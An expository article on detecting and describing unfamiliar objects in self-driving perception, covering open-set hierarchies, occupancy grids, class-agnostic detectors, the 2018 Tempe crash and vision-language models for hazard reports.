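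The problem of shared features returns here, because objects that call for the same response may look nothing like each other. It is unclear from the experiments how serious this is. Linderman and colleagues found no apparent benefit from a tree based on visual similarity over trees based on meaning, with AUROC values for detecting unknown images between 91% and 94% for both. That is mildly encouraging for behavioural trees. But the visual tree also had a different shape, with only two branches at each node, and the test measured whether the system noticed unknown images, not whether it placed them correctly. The Mapillary results are less encouraging, since grouping signs by meaning was associated with much lower accuracy.

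A behavioural category can probably work if it consists of a few groups that each have a recognisable look. "Vulnerable person" could include people on foot, in wheelchairs and in pushchairs, and someone using a new mobility aid would need to resemble only one of these groups. The category would fail for an object whose behaviour can't be inferred from its appearance.

### When a wrong category is worse than none

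If the car labels a deer "unknown obstacle", it may start to drive around the deer just as the deer moves. If the label were only "unknown", the car might slow down and leave more room. A wrong superclass can be more dangerous than no description because it can make the planner less cautious.

Tree distance ignores this difference. Mistaking an animal for an obstacle is as many steps as mistaking an obstacle for an animal. Suppose the system gives an object a probability q of being an animal and 1 − q of being a fixed obstacle. Suppose also that waiting behind a fixed obstacle has a cost of 10, driving round an animal has a cost of 100, and the cautious response to "unknown" has a cost of 3 in either case. These numbers are invented, but the order is plausible. The expected costs are

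- "animal": 10 × (1 − q)
- "obstacle": 100 × q
- "unknown": 3.

If q is 0.2, the expected loss is 8 for "animal", 20 for "obstacle" and 3 for the broader category. The object is probably an obstacle, and tree distance would also favour that label, but answering "obstacle" has the highest expected loss. With these losses, the system should answer "obstacle" only if q is below 3% and "animal" only if q is above 70%.

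A developer could replace the tree distances in ProHOC's final step with such costs and leave the rest of the method unchanged. The result would still depend on the probabilities being roughly right, and a network can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar object's superclass too. If the depth-one network gives the deer a 99% probability of being an obstacle, q is 1% and the system chooses the dangerous label. Developers could prevent some of these errors by adding a separate OOD score and having the system respond cautiously whenever an object is very unlike the training data, whatever its superclass, but this would cause more false alarms.

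### How far a label may retreat

A system can avoid wrong categories by giving very broad answers, but these soon become useless. "Object" is always correct, and "vehicle" covers everything from a child's scooter to a 40-tonne lorry. Even with "pedestrian or cyclist", the planner would have to allow for anything from 4 to 12 metres of movement in three seconds, based on the average speeds in nuScenes.

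*Hi-OSCAR* (2025), which recognises human activities rather than road objects, shows both kinds of error. A threshold controls how far up the tree its answers go. For the three unknown activities it plots, answers first came closer to the right node as they became broader, then moved steadily further away as they approached the root. For running, the best threshold was 0.85. A developer could look for the best threshold on road data by treating some known classes as unknown, but that threshold might not suit objects of a very different kind.

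*Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) continues this line of research and describes the aim as assigning an unknown input to the most appropriate node. When the classes are species, that node is the closest known ancestor. For a self-driving car, it may be better to choose the permitted labels in advance and allow a superclass only if all its members call for roughly the same response. "Slow-moving vehicle" would qualify, but "vehicle" would be too broad. "Animal" is a borderline case, since a car may brake hard for a deer but should not for a pigeon when a lorry is close behind. The developer could split it into large and small animals, which cameras and lidar can often tell apart even when the species is unfamiliar.

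If no permitted category is probable enough, the system should label the object "unknown" rather than move further up the category tree. The planner then needs other information, such as the object's size, position and movement, to decide whether the car can pass.

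## Detecting obstacles without naming them

A mattress in the lane fits no label in a category tree of road users, but sensors can still show that something fills part of the lane, is two metres long and hasn't moved for the last second. A planner can act on these physical properties without knowing what the object is.

The most useful properties are whether a piece of space is occupied, how large the object in it is, whether it moves, and whether it is on the drivable surface. Like "slow-moving vehicle", these are abstractions that leave out detail the planner may not need. But sensors can measure some of them directly, so the training data doesn't have to contain anything like a mattress.

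### From laser returns to a blocked lane

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and records whether each one contains something. *UnsDrive* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to fill such a grid from lidar. Each laser ray travels in a straight line until it hits something. A cell is occupied if any ray ends in it, free if rays only pass through it, and unobserved if no ray reaches it.

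Suppose the cells are half a metre long and a ray hits the mattress 20.2 metres away. The ray has passed through the first 40 cells, so they are free unless another ray ends in one of them. The 41st cell is occupied, and the cells behind it stay unobserved unless another ray reaches them.

Rays that hit the road also end in a cell, so the system has to remove the ground before it looks for obstacles. It can then flatten the remaining cells into a map seen from above. A lane 3.5 metres wide spans seven cells. If a mattress or a sofa lies across four of them, three cells remain free, or 1.5 metres. A car 1.9 metres wide can't pass, so the lane is blocked.

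Counting neighbouring occupied cells gives the object's size, and comparing successive grids gives its movement. If a group of occupied cells shifts by 0.65 metres in half a second, the object is moving at 1.3 metres per second.

Cameras don't measure distance directly, so a camera-based system uses a neural network to predict which cells are occupied. The network learned from recordings, so it may mark the wrong cells when an object looks unusual. A lidar grid depends less on training data, but it may miss a thin cable or a distant plank because such objects can return very few points.

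### Space that no sensor has seen

The mattress could also be hidden behind a parked lorry. A planner that treats unobserved cells as free would then plan a path straight through it. UnsDrive, which plans paths for vehicles in open-pit mines, instead gives unobserved space its own probability. It traces the rays from N successive lidar scans and calculates the visibility of each cell:

V = (scans in which a ray reached the cell) / N.

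A network separately uses camera images to predict the probability that each cell is free or contains an obstacle. UnsDrive multiplies these probabilities by V and assigns the remaining 1 − V to "unknown". If rays reached a cell in six of ten scans, V is 0.6. A prediction of 90% "free" and 10% "obstacle" then becomes 54% free, 6% obstacle and 40% unknown.

Each point on a planned path then has a risk

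r = P_obstacle + α P_unknown,

where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the risk in this cell is 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26, more than four times the risk from the obstacle probability alone. During training, UnsDrive penalises paths whose risk exceeds a tolerance. When it drives, it generates several candidate paths and uses the same probabilities to choose among them.

Zeng and colleagues added these components one at a time. The path error and collision rate in the table come from comparing three-second plans with recorded simulator drives. The success rate comes from simulated drives in which the planner controlled the vehicle.

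| Version | Average path error | Collision rate | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.96 m | 0.39% | 55.1% |
| With unknown-aware occupancy | 0.71 m | 0.26% | 63.9% |
| With the penalty on risky paths as well | 0.58 m | 0.14% | 65.6% |
| With the choice among candidate paths as well | 0.44 m | 0.10% | 68.6% |

The occupancy component raised the share of successful drives the most, by 8.8 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues credit the modelling of unknown regions, but this step appears to add the whole occupancy representation, so some of the gain may come from the occupied and free cells. The full version still failed in nearly a third of the drives, and all the tests were in simulated mines, where pits and stockpiles hide much of the terrain. "Unknown" here means unseen space, so the experiment doesn't test how the planner handles unfamiliar objects in plain view.

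### Learning what objects have in common

Because lidar can miss such obstacles, developers also want cameras to detect objects of any kind, which is called class-agnostic detection. Detectors can mistake unfamiliar objects for background, so several researchers train them to estimate "objectness", a score for how likely a box is to contain an object of any class. The detectors learn this score from known objects, and the researchers hope it also works for unfamiliar ones.

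The result depends on how they define objectness. Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024), in *UNCOVER*, compare three definitions. Suppose two parked cars fill neighbouring boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector proposes a box of the same size that covers half of each. During training, the three scores would have these targets:

- The built-in score of YOLOX, the detector that UNCOVER modifies, is 0 because the proposed box matches neither car.
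- Intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, is 5,000/15,000, or 0.33, for either car.
- UNCOVER's occupancy score, the share of the proposed box that lies within the boxes of any labelled objects, is 10,000/10,000, or 1.

The first two scores are lower for a badly placed box, even when it is full of objects. A detector will probably place its boxes badly around something it has never seen, so the occupancy score should transfer better. If a box fails the usual confidence threshold but has a high enough occupancy score, UNCOVER keeps it as an unknown object. It also trains an "unknown" class on everyday objects from other image collections, which is a form of outlier exposure.

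The table shows the share of unknown objects found with each score. The rest of the detector was the same.

| Test images | YOLOX score | IoU | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 13.2% | 11.7% | 15.7% |
| BDD100K | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 48.6% | 52.5% | 58.6% |
| AnomalyTrack | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| ObstacleTrack | 75.6% | 73.3% | 77.8% |

The occupancy score did at least as well as the others on every test, but its gain was large only on Fishyscapes. The percentages suggest that ObstacleTrack had only 45 unknown objects, so the 2.2-point lead there would be a single object. UNCOVER missed 84% of the unknown objects on Cityscapes, which include wheelchairs, animals and movable bins. Schmarje and colleagues explain that many of these objects are small and partly hidden in the background.

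UNCOVER processed 26 images per second, compared with about three for two methods that score every pixel. But one of those methods, RPL, found 70% of the unknown objects on Fishyscapes, while UNCOVER found 50% when both were trained with the same outside images.

Schmarje and colleagues use a depth map to remove false alarms caused by shadows and drawings on the road. Within a detection box, the distance to a flat road increases steadily from bottom to top, while the distance to an upright object hardly changes. Their filter rejects a box if too few of its pixels have nearly constant depth. It reduced the UNCOVER detector's false-positive rate on the road by 23% on Cityscapes and 25% on Fishyscapes, and the detector still found as many unknown objects. However, the filter might reject a real obstacle that lies flat on the road, such as a steel plate.

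### Only the objects on the road

A detector that reported every object in view would overload the planner with balconies, flowerpots and wheel nuts. *Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception* (Bunel, Guériau and colleagues, 2024) defines an object of interest as something that can decide to move, gives information about traffic rules, or is an obstacle in the drivable area. A ball therefore counts if it is on the road but not if it is on a balcony.

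Their detector, ADOS, estimates whether an object is on the road from a strip of pixels around the lower third of its box:

on-road score = drivable pixels in the strip / all pixels in the strip.

The on-road score is the fraction of pixels that show a drivable surface, so 480 out of 600 gives a score of 0.8. "Drivable" here includes pavements and open ground. ADOS learns the score from simulated images in which every pixel has a label, then estimates it for new images. When the classifier labels a box as background, ADOS reports an unknown object if the predicted IoU is above 0.5 and the on-road score is above 0.4.

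Bunel and colleagues tested ADOS on images from the driving simulator CARLA and on CODA, a collection of real road images with unusual objects. Precision is the share of reported unknowns that are correct, and recall is the share of unknown objects found. They could not measure precision on CODA because its annotators did not label every object.

| Detector | Precision, CARLA | Recall, CARLA | Recall, CODA |
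|---|---|---|---|
| ORE, an earlier method | 10% | 1% | 3% |
| ADOS without the on-road score | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| ADOS | 21% | 10% | 8% |

About four in five of ADOS's reports on CARLA were false, and it missed about nine in ten unknown objects on both datasets. Even its gain in precision is uncertain, because ADOS was the only one of the three trained on CARLA images. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't ready for use where safety is at stake.

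They consider precision more important than recall, since other sensors may find what the camera misses and a planner can't trust a detector that is often wrong. Schmarje and colleagues put recall first. They argue that missing an obstacle can be worse than giving it the wrong traffic class, because the planner may respond to the wrong class much as it would to the right one. Low recall is acceptable only if another sensor finds the missed obstacle, and a wrong class is harmless only if the planner doesn't rely on it too heavily.

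### Separating one unknown from another

*Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge* (Gasperini, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2022) describes a task called holistic segmentation. The system has to assign known classes to familiar pixels and divide unfamiliar ones into individual objects, without any examples of unknown objects in training. Separating the objects matters because two dogs standing side by side may appear as one patch of unfamiliar pixels, and the system has to track each dog if they run in different directions.

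Their network is U3HS, one of the two in the fog experiments described earlier. It marks a pixel as unknown if its evidential uncertainty u is high enough:

u ≥ μ + tσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of u over the training pixels, and the developer chooses t. If μ is 0.05, σ is 0.03 and t is 3, the threshold is 0.14.

U3HS also gives each pixel an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for pixels of the same object and different for pixels of different objects. It learns to do this from known objects such as cars and pedestrians. A clustering algorithm then groups the unknown pixels by their embeddings, so that each unknown object, such as a dog, ideally becomes its own group. Pixels that fit no group revert to the class the network first predicted, so a very small obstacle could be labeled "road" again.

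Gasperini and colleagues tested the network on Cityscapes, Lost and Found and a large collection of everyday photographs. The AP values from the fog experiments measure how well it finds unfamiliar pixels, but not how well it separates neighbouring objects.

### Harmful or harmless

Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, go further and replace class names with two labels, "harmful" and "harmless". They define a danger zone in front of the car, roughly as wide as a lane, that turns with the steering angle. Its depth is

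depth in metres = 2 × speed in metres per second + minimum safe distance.

An object is harmful if enough of its base lies inside the zone. Taha and colleagues don't give a value for the minimum safe distance. If it is 5 metres, the zone is 25 metres deep at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), so a hay bale 20 metres ahead in the lane is harmful. At 5 metres per second, the zone is 15 metres deep and the bale is harmless.

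The formula suits town speeds better than motorway speeds, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the zone would be 65 metres deep. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs 64 metres to stop, which leaves almost no room for the distance it travels before the brakes act.

Taha and colleagues used the zone to label objects in CARLA, then trained a detector on camera images, lidar scans, speed and steering angle. The detector never received the zone's coordinates, so it had to learn the rule from the labels. The test images included 11 kinds of object missing from the training data, such as barrels, hay bales and shopping bags.

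The detector's AP for harmful objects was 74.0 on familiar kinds and 71.4 on unseen ones, so unfamiliarity made little difference. Counting detections that match no object as false alarms lowers the AP for unseen harmful objects to 65.2. It lowers the AP for unseen harmless objects much more, from 72.5 to 34.5, because the detector often labelled bits of background as harmless objects. When the detector confused the two labels, it most often called an object harmful one or two frames (0.3 to 0.6 seconds) too early, which is the safer error.

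This is a good result for finding unseen objects, although the test objects came from the same simulator as the training objects, and Taha and colleagues did not compare the detector with other methods. The labels add less than a reader might expect from their names, because once a detector has found an object's position, a few lines of code can check whether the object is inside the zone.

This definition of harm depends only on the object's position and the car's motion. A shopping bag and a concrete block in the same place get the same label, and a child about to run into the road is labelled harmless until she enters the zone. Taha and colleagues acknowledge that real harm also depends on what the object is, and they describe their rule as a first step.

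### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report HAR-19/03, the sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

The system labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant an unknown object. To predict an object's path, the system usually began by assigning it a goal based on its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was assigned the goal of continuing along that lane. The system then combined the goal with the object's previous positions. Whenever the label changed, it stopped using those earlier positions. An "other" object had no goal, so the system assumed it would stay where it was and ignored it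 unless it was directly in the car's path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Previous positions | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None, first detection | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | None, treated as new | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Dropped | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Used | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Dropped at each change | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
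| 2.6 | Bicycle | Dropped | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Used | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Dropped | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Dropped | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. The system then delayed braking for one second, as designed, and the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator had been looking down while her phone streamed a television show. According to the NTSB, the operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force if she had been paying attention.

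The label "other" was already an abstraction, and it was accurate because the system had not identified the object. It still contributed to the failure because the designers had designed the system to treat objects with that label as stationary. A pedestrian can walk almost the width of a lane on that road in three seconds.

A simple occupancy grid would have shown an obstacle on the road from the start, but the cells in the car's own lane would have stayed free until about 1.5 seconds before impact. An on-road score like the one in ADOS could have marked the pedestrian as relevant much earlier, since she was already on the roadway when first detected, but it wouldn't have shown where she was going.

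The danger zone would also have reacted late. At 44 mph, or about 20 metres per second, it would have been about 44 metres deep with the 5-metre minimum assumed above. The zone would have reached her about 2.2 seconds before impact, but she was first recorded in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact. The car was then about 28 metres away and needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s², the system's braking limit.

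Tracking the pedestrian's movement would probably have helped most. If the system had kept her positions from 5.2 seconds before impact, it would have had 1.3 seconds of sideways movement to use by 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was still 74 metres away. It would only have needed to link successive lidar detections to the same object.

A broader category would have helped if it had kept the label steady, so that the system kept using her previous positions. Merging pedestrians and bicyclists wouldn't have been enough, because most of the changes were between "vehicle" and "other". Even a steady label could have misled the system. Both times the label lasted long enough for the system to use her previous positions, the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because it assigned that goal to vehicles and bicycles.

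After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the new version on the recorded sensor data. Uber reported that the system recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new version contained other changes and also classified her correctly, so the rerun doesn't show how much keeping the positions helped.

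### What is lost without a name

A crumpled plastic bag and a rock may have the same size and shape, and so fill the same cells of an occupancy grid. The car can drive over the bag, but the rock could damage it or throw it off course. If the planner treats both as solid, the car will brake unnecessarily for the bag, and if it treats both as harmless, the car will hit the rock.

Naming an object matters even more for predicting its movement. In a lidar scan, a child standing still at the kerb can look like a post of the same height, but three seconds later the child could be in the middle of the lane. The Uber system's rule for "other" objects in effect assumed that every unknown object would stay still. Assuming instead that any unknown object might move into the lane would be safer for the child but would make driving difficult. At walking pace, an object two metres from the lane could enter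 it in 1.5 seconds, so the car would have to slow down for every bin and signpost it couldn't name.

Past movement helps with an object that is already moving, as in Tempe, but it can't distinguish the child from the post while both are still.

### Running geometry and classification together

A system can both measure an object and name it. The occupancy grid can show which cells the car must avoid, while the classifier estimates how the object in them might move. If the classifier fails, the grid still marks those cells as occupied.

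Some evidence suggests that one network can detect unknown objects without getting worse at recognizing known ones. UNCOVER estimates the class and the occupancy score side by side. Its AP for known classes on Cityscapes was 35.9, compared with 34.4 when the same detector used YOLOX's built-in score. Bunel and colleagues found that AP, precision and recall for known objects stayed the same when ADOS also reported unknown ones. This follows from the design, because ADOS searches for unknown objects only among boxes that the classifier has already rejected.

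The training can still make a detector worse at detecting known objects. Bunel and colleagues trained ADOS on simulated images to teach it the on-road score. Compared with the original detector, its AP for known objects was higher on CARLA (36 versus 29) but lower on everyday photographs (24 versus 43). They attribute the drop to classes missing from the simulated images. To avoid a similar drop for rare known classes, such as wheelchairs, a developer would have to keep them in the images used for this step.

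The Tempe vehicle also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could have run in parallel but was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Because Volvo's system also recognises pedestrians, these results are evidence for an independent second system rather than for detecting obstacles without naming them.

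Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system would have priority in each situation.

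## Describing unfamiliar scenes with language models and rules

Suppose a mattress lies in the left lane, hidden from a car's lidar and cameras by other traffic. Three cars in the left lane ahead move to the right lane at the same spot. A human driver would guess that something is blocking the lane and prepare to move over too. The description "traffic is steering around something" is an abstraction of the whole scene, and an autonomous car can act on it before its sensors detect the mattress.

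Some researchers describe unfamiliar scenes using hand-written rules about how other vehicles behave. Others use vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images and text together and can describe a scene in words.

### Inferring an obstacle from other cars

*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* adds a layer of logical rules to a neural perception system. Neural networks supply the facts that the rules use. One network produces the overhead map mentioned earlier, which covers 100 by 100 metres. Another assigns each nearby vehicle one of six behaviours, such as "lane follow" or "change lane right". A clustering algorithm then groups two or more vehicles that began the same behaviour in nearly the same place within 20 seconds.

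The obstacle rule is a default with exceptions. In words, if a group of vehicles changes lane at the same place, no intersection is nearby and the detector reports no obstacle there, then the detector has probably missed one. For the mattress, the reasoning would run as follows:

1. The behaviour network labels three cars "change lane right" within a few seconds of each other.
2. The clustering algorithm groups them and records the new behaviour, its location, and the frames in which it starts and ends.
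3. The system looks for an intersection, which would explain why several cars changed lane. It finds none.
4. The detector's output contains no obstacle at that location, so it conflicts with the cars' behaviour. The system assumes that the behaviour is right and the detector wrong.
5. The system adds an obstacle to the output and gives the lane changes as the reason.

None of these steps requires the training data to include a mattress. But the rule can go wrong if its list of exceptions is incomplete. For example, two drivers who move right to leave a motorway would also form a group, and without an exception for exits, the system would add an obstacle that doesn't exist. The rule is also useless on an empty road, and the researchers tested it in denser traffic because group behaviour is more common there.

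Similar rules correct the network's reading of a traffic light's colour. If the vehicle in front has stopped at the light, or a group of vehicles is driving across the intersection, the light is probably red. When the rules and the network disagree, the system follows the rules.

### What triggers the rules, and how well they worked

The researchers tried running the rules on every frame and, to save computing time, only when the network's uncertainty passed a threshold. For traffic lights they used aleatoric uncertainty, which is high when no answer has a high probability. For obstacles they used the evidential measure u described earlier. They ran all the tests in the CARLA simulator.

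| Test | Rules run | Accuracy, network alone | Accuracy, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | On every frame | 24–76% | 41–85% |
| Traffic lights, with noise added | When uncertainty is high | 61–79% | 83–96% |
| Stopped vehicle blocking the lane | On every frame | 23–93% | 100% |
| Animals on the road | When uncertainty is high | 93–94% | 95–96% |

The rules raised accuracy in every traffic-light recording. However, in the tests where the rules ran on every frame, the network they were compared with was weak. Its accuracy was below 50% in five of the eight recordings, even though it was answering a yes-or-no question: whether a red light required the car to stop.

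The 100% score for stopped vehicles is limited evidence of accuracy, because every frame in those recordings contained an obstruction and the surrounding traffic always changed lane as a group. A program that always answered "obstacle" would have scored the same, and the test could not reveal false alarms like the one at the motorway exit.

The animal test comes closest to a rare event. The network had never trained on animals and found none of them, but its accuracy was still 93–94% because few frames contained one. With the added layer, the system found the animals in 29% of the frames that contained them in one town and 33% in the other, with no false alarms. The researchers attribute the misses to uncertainty, which triggers the layer, not rising in every frame with an animal. The paper also describes the layer as using high uncertainty to identify the animals, so this result may show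 little about reasoning from traffic.

### Naming objects the driving data doesn't contain

The obstacle rule does not name the mattress, but a VLM often can. CLIP, a widely used VLM, has one network for images and one for text. It learned from web pictures and their captions to give each picture features close to those of its own caption. To label an object, a developer compares its image features with the text features of phrases such as "a kangaroo", "a plastic bag" and "a car", and picks the closest phrase. The developer can add phrases without retraining the model, so researchers call this open-vocabulary recognition. Other VLMs pass the image features to a language model, which writes a description without a list of phrases.

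A detector trained on nuScenes has no class for kangaroos, but the web contains many pictures of them, so a kangaroo that is OOD for the detector can be in-distribution for a VLM trained on web data. AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2025) suggest in *2COOOL* that a model with this broad knowledge might identify an unusual object that no driving dataset has labelled.

The VLM also has a limited training distribution, so fewer things are unfamiliar to it, but some still are. Kangaroos in its training photos are usually in focus and fairly large, while a dashcam at night may record one as a dark shape 40 pixels high. A vehicle that goes on sale after the VLM's training will also be missing from its data. If the system matches each object to the closest phrase in a fixed list, an object that fits none of them still gets a name unless the developer sets a minimum similarity.

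### Hazards in dashcam videos

*COOOL* (Challenge Of Out-Of-Label; AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) tests whether systems can recognise hazards outside the usual label sets. It has more than 200 dashcam videos with hazards such as kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke, as well as ordinary cars and pedestrians. More than 10,000 of the annotated objects are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. The organisers released the dataset only for evaluation, so the teams had no labelled videos to train on.

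In COOOL, a system has to determine when the driver began to react, which object was the hazard and what the hazard was. The final score is the average accuracy on the three tasks. The organisers supply a box around every object, so COOOL doesn't test whether a system can find an unfamiliar object.

The winning entry, *Addressing Out-of-Label Hazard Detection in Dashcam Videos* (Duong and Gomez-Krämer, 2025), detected the driver's reaction from unusual changes in speed and sound. It combined simple rules to choose the hazard and used VLMs only to describe it. Picek, Čermák and Hanzl (2024) came second of 32 teams with *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving*, which reduced the error of the organisers' baseline by 33%. A reduction of that size would, for example, raise a score from 40% to 60%.

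Picek and colleagues also used a VLM, Molmo, only for the descriptions. In one example, they asked it for a short caption and got "Large bush obstructs road ahead." When they asked for the five most likely labels, they got "vehicle", "bush", "animal", "obstacle" and "hazard". COOOL's scoring accepts any description that contains the right label, so this list would count as correct whether the object was a vehicle, a bush or an animal. The list would be of very little use to a planner, because those three objects call for different responses.

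Every COOOL video contains at least one hazard, and Picek and colleagues used this fact. A car in ordinary driving can't assume a hazard is present, and the scores don't measure how often these systems would raise false alarms on ordinary roads.

The follow-up challenge, 2COOOL, requires a written incident report and has about 700 videos from COOOL and two other collections. *Hierarchical Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Incident Reports from Dashcam Videos* (2025) says the videos last from a few seconds to several tens of seconds. A system first estimates the time until the incident and the severity of any crash, and identifies whether the incident is a hazard or an accident, what kind it is and who is involved. A VLM then uses these answers to write a report such as "a deer suddenly darts across the road, forcing the driver to brake abruptly".

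AlShami and colleagues planned to grade the reports by their overlap with reference texts and by human ranking. They wrote their paper before the challenge opened, so it contains no scores. One purpose is to search large amounts of driving data for valuable incidents, and a good report would help with that even hours after the drive. Neither challenge measures whether a car would have driven better.

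### Testing whether descriptions improve driving

In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both the descriptions and the planned paths. Their dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. A VLM rated the difficulty of recordings from the driverless-car company Motional, and human experts checked the ones with high ratings. A clip qualified only if something in the scene made the car brake, yield, stop, change lane or otherwise alter its behaviour, so an unusual object alone was not enough.

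The annotations cover where objects are, why the car acted as it did, and whether other actions would have been safe, suboptimal or unsafe. The table shows how two VLMs answered questions on these subjects. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no training on nuReasoning, and Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B before and after training on it.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-9B before | Qwen3.5-9B after |
|---|---|---|---|
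| Multiple-choice questions about geometry | 69.2% | 47.9% | 93.3% |
| Giving an object's coordinates | 2.4% | 0.3% | 52.2% |
| Multiple-choice questions about driving decisions | 54.9% | 44.9% | 74.4% |
| Judging alternative actions | 38.3% | 47.2% | 83.4% |
| Predicting a path to within 1 metre on average | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

Without training on driving data, the models often described the scene correctly in general terms but almost never got exact positions right. A planner needs those positions, because "a child ahead on the right" doesn't determine how far the car must steer. Training greatly improved the models' accuracy on positions but barely improved it on precise future movement.

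To see whether the annotations also improve driving, Huang and colleagues trained a model called nuVLA, which turns camera images directly into a five-second path. One version learned only from recorded paths, while another also learned from the annotations for the same clips. The planning score combines five parts, each between 0 and 1:

score = collision × road × (0.3 progress + 0.2 comfort + 0.5 human-likeness).

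The collision part penalises crashes that are the car's fault, and the road part penalises leaving the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a path that does badly on either gets a low score even if it is smooth. The annotations raised the score from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100, and the average distance between the planned and recorded paths fell from 1.94 to 1.56 metres. Putting the average values of the five parts into the formula suggests that about half the gain in score came from fewer collisions and departures from the road.

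Because both versions were trained on the same clips, this is good evidence that the annotations help. It's weaker evidence about unfamiliar events, because the training set had 17,000 difficult clips from the same collection as the test clips. Many of them show roadworks. When the researchers limited roadworks to 20% of the training clips, the score fell to 68.1, although this also left the model with less data overall.

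In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tie each explanation to a place in the image. They annotated 416,119 frames from Waymo's public collection of difficult driving scenes. If a scene shows a construction worker holding a stop sign, a model trained on these annotations should point to the worker, describe what the worker is doing and will probably do next, explain what this means for the car, choose an action and then produce a path.

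Bao and colleagues trained eight models with and without these annotations and scored their paths on 456 frames, using paths that human raters had graded. With the annotations, the best model, Alpamayo-1.5, scored 7.81, up from 6.66, and its average distance from the recorded path over five seconds fell from 3.49 to 2.94 metres.

The average improvements over all eight models look larger but are less informative. The distance fell by 7.84 metres on average, mainly because four models not designed for driving started with errors of 13 to 28 metres. A fairer test kept the written reasoning and removed only the links to the image. Restoring the links raised the rater score from 7.10 to 7.81 for Alpamayo-1.5 but only from 7.44 to 7.54 for Qwen3-VL.

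The trained models were much better at naming important objects than at describing their behaviour. For the objects they located, they got the type right 90–98% of the time, the current state 45–71% and the likely next movement 42–58%. The models saw only single frames, which makes movement hard to judge. But predicting movement is one of the main reasons for naming an object, so a correct name may help the planner less than expected.

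In both studies, the planned paths improved as well as the descriptions, but only in tests on recordings. In nuReasoning's test, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever path the model chooses, so the score can't measure whether a cyclist would have swerved in response or whether the car could recover from a small mistake.

### Hazards the prompt doesn't mention

A VLM may fail to report a hazard that it can recognise. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, compared what models report when asked narrow and open questions. The driving part of the study used 36 written scenes, each describing the vehicle ahead and another hazard, such as a child entering the road.

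| Instruction | Share of scenes in which the models reported the hazard |
|---|---|
| Report all hazards | about 100% |
| Report the lead vehicle's status | 58–97%, depending on the model |
| Report only the lead vehicle and mention nothing else | 8–33% |

A model told to mention nothing else is arguably just following instructions. Shin replies that people also miss things because of their assigned task, as when viewers counting basketball passes overlook a person in a gorilla suit. The middle row matters most for driving, because a developer could easily ask for the lead vehicle's status but would have no good reason to forbid a model to mention a child. When asked for the lead vehicle's status, the worst of the four models left out the hazard in 42% of scenes.

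The effect was stronger in radiology, where the same four models reported a second, life-threatening finding in only 8–53% of cases when asked about a lung nodule. Shin suggests that the driving hazards were harder to ignore. If so, the driving figures may be too optimistic for less obvious hazards, such as a cable across the road. The driving figures also come from text that states the hazard explicitly, so they exclude cases where a model fails to detect it.

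To address this, Shin has another model review the same input with an open instruction and flag anything the report left out. In 24 radiology scenes, this raised the share of findings reported from 0% to 100%. In 24 scenes with nothing to add, the reviewer raised three false alerts, none of them for an acute finding. Shin did not test the reviewer on driving scenes, where it would also have to finish in time for the car to react.

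### Objects that aren't there

Open questions can make a model invent objects. As a control, Shin gave four models 11 images, mostly chest X-rays, with nothing added to them. When asked to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in 36% of the images, and the other models did so in 0–18%. These percentages are rough because there were only 11 images. When asked only to count ribs, none of the models invented anything. A developer who broadens a prompt to catch more hazards may therefore also get more false reports.

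Bao and colleagues argue that text-only explanations let a model rely on what usually appears in such sentences instead of what is in the image, so they make the model point to every object it mentions. After training, when a prediction matched a real important object, Alpamayo-1.5 placed its point on the object in 92% of cases and the earlier Alpamayo-R1 in 40%. These figures therefore leave out invented objects. The trained models misjudged whether the scene contained anything important in 9–14% of frames, which gives some indication of how often they invent objects, though the figure also includes omissions.

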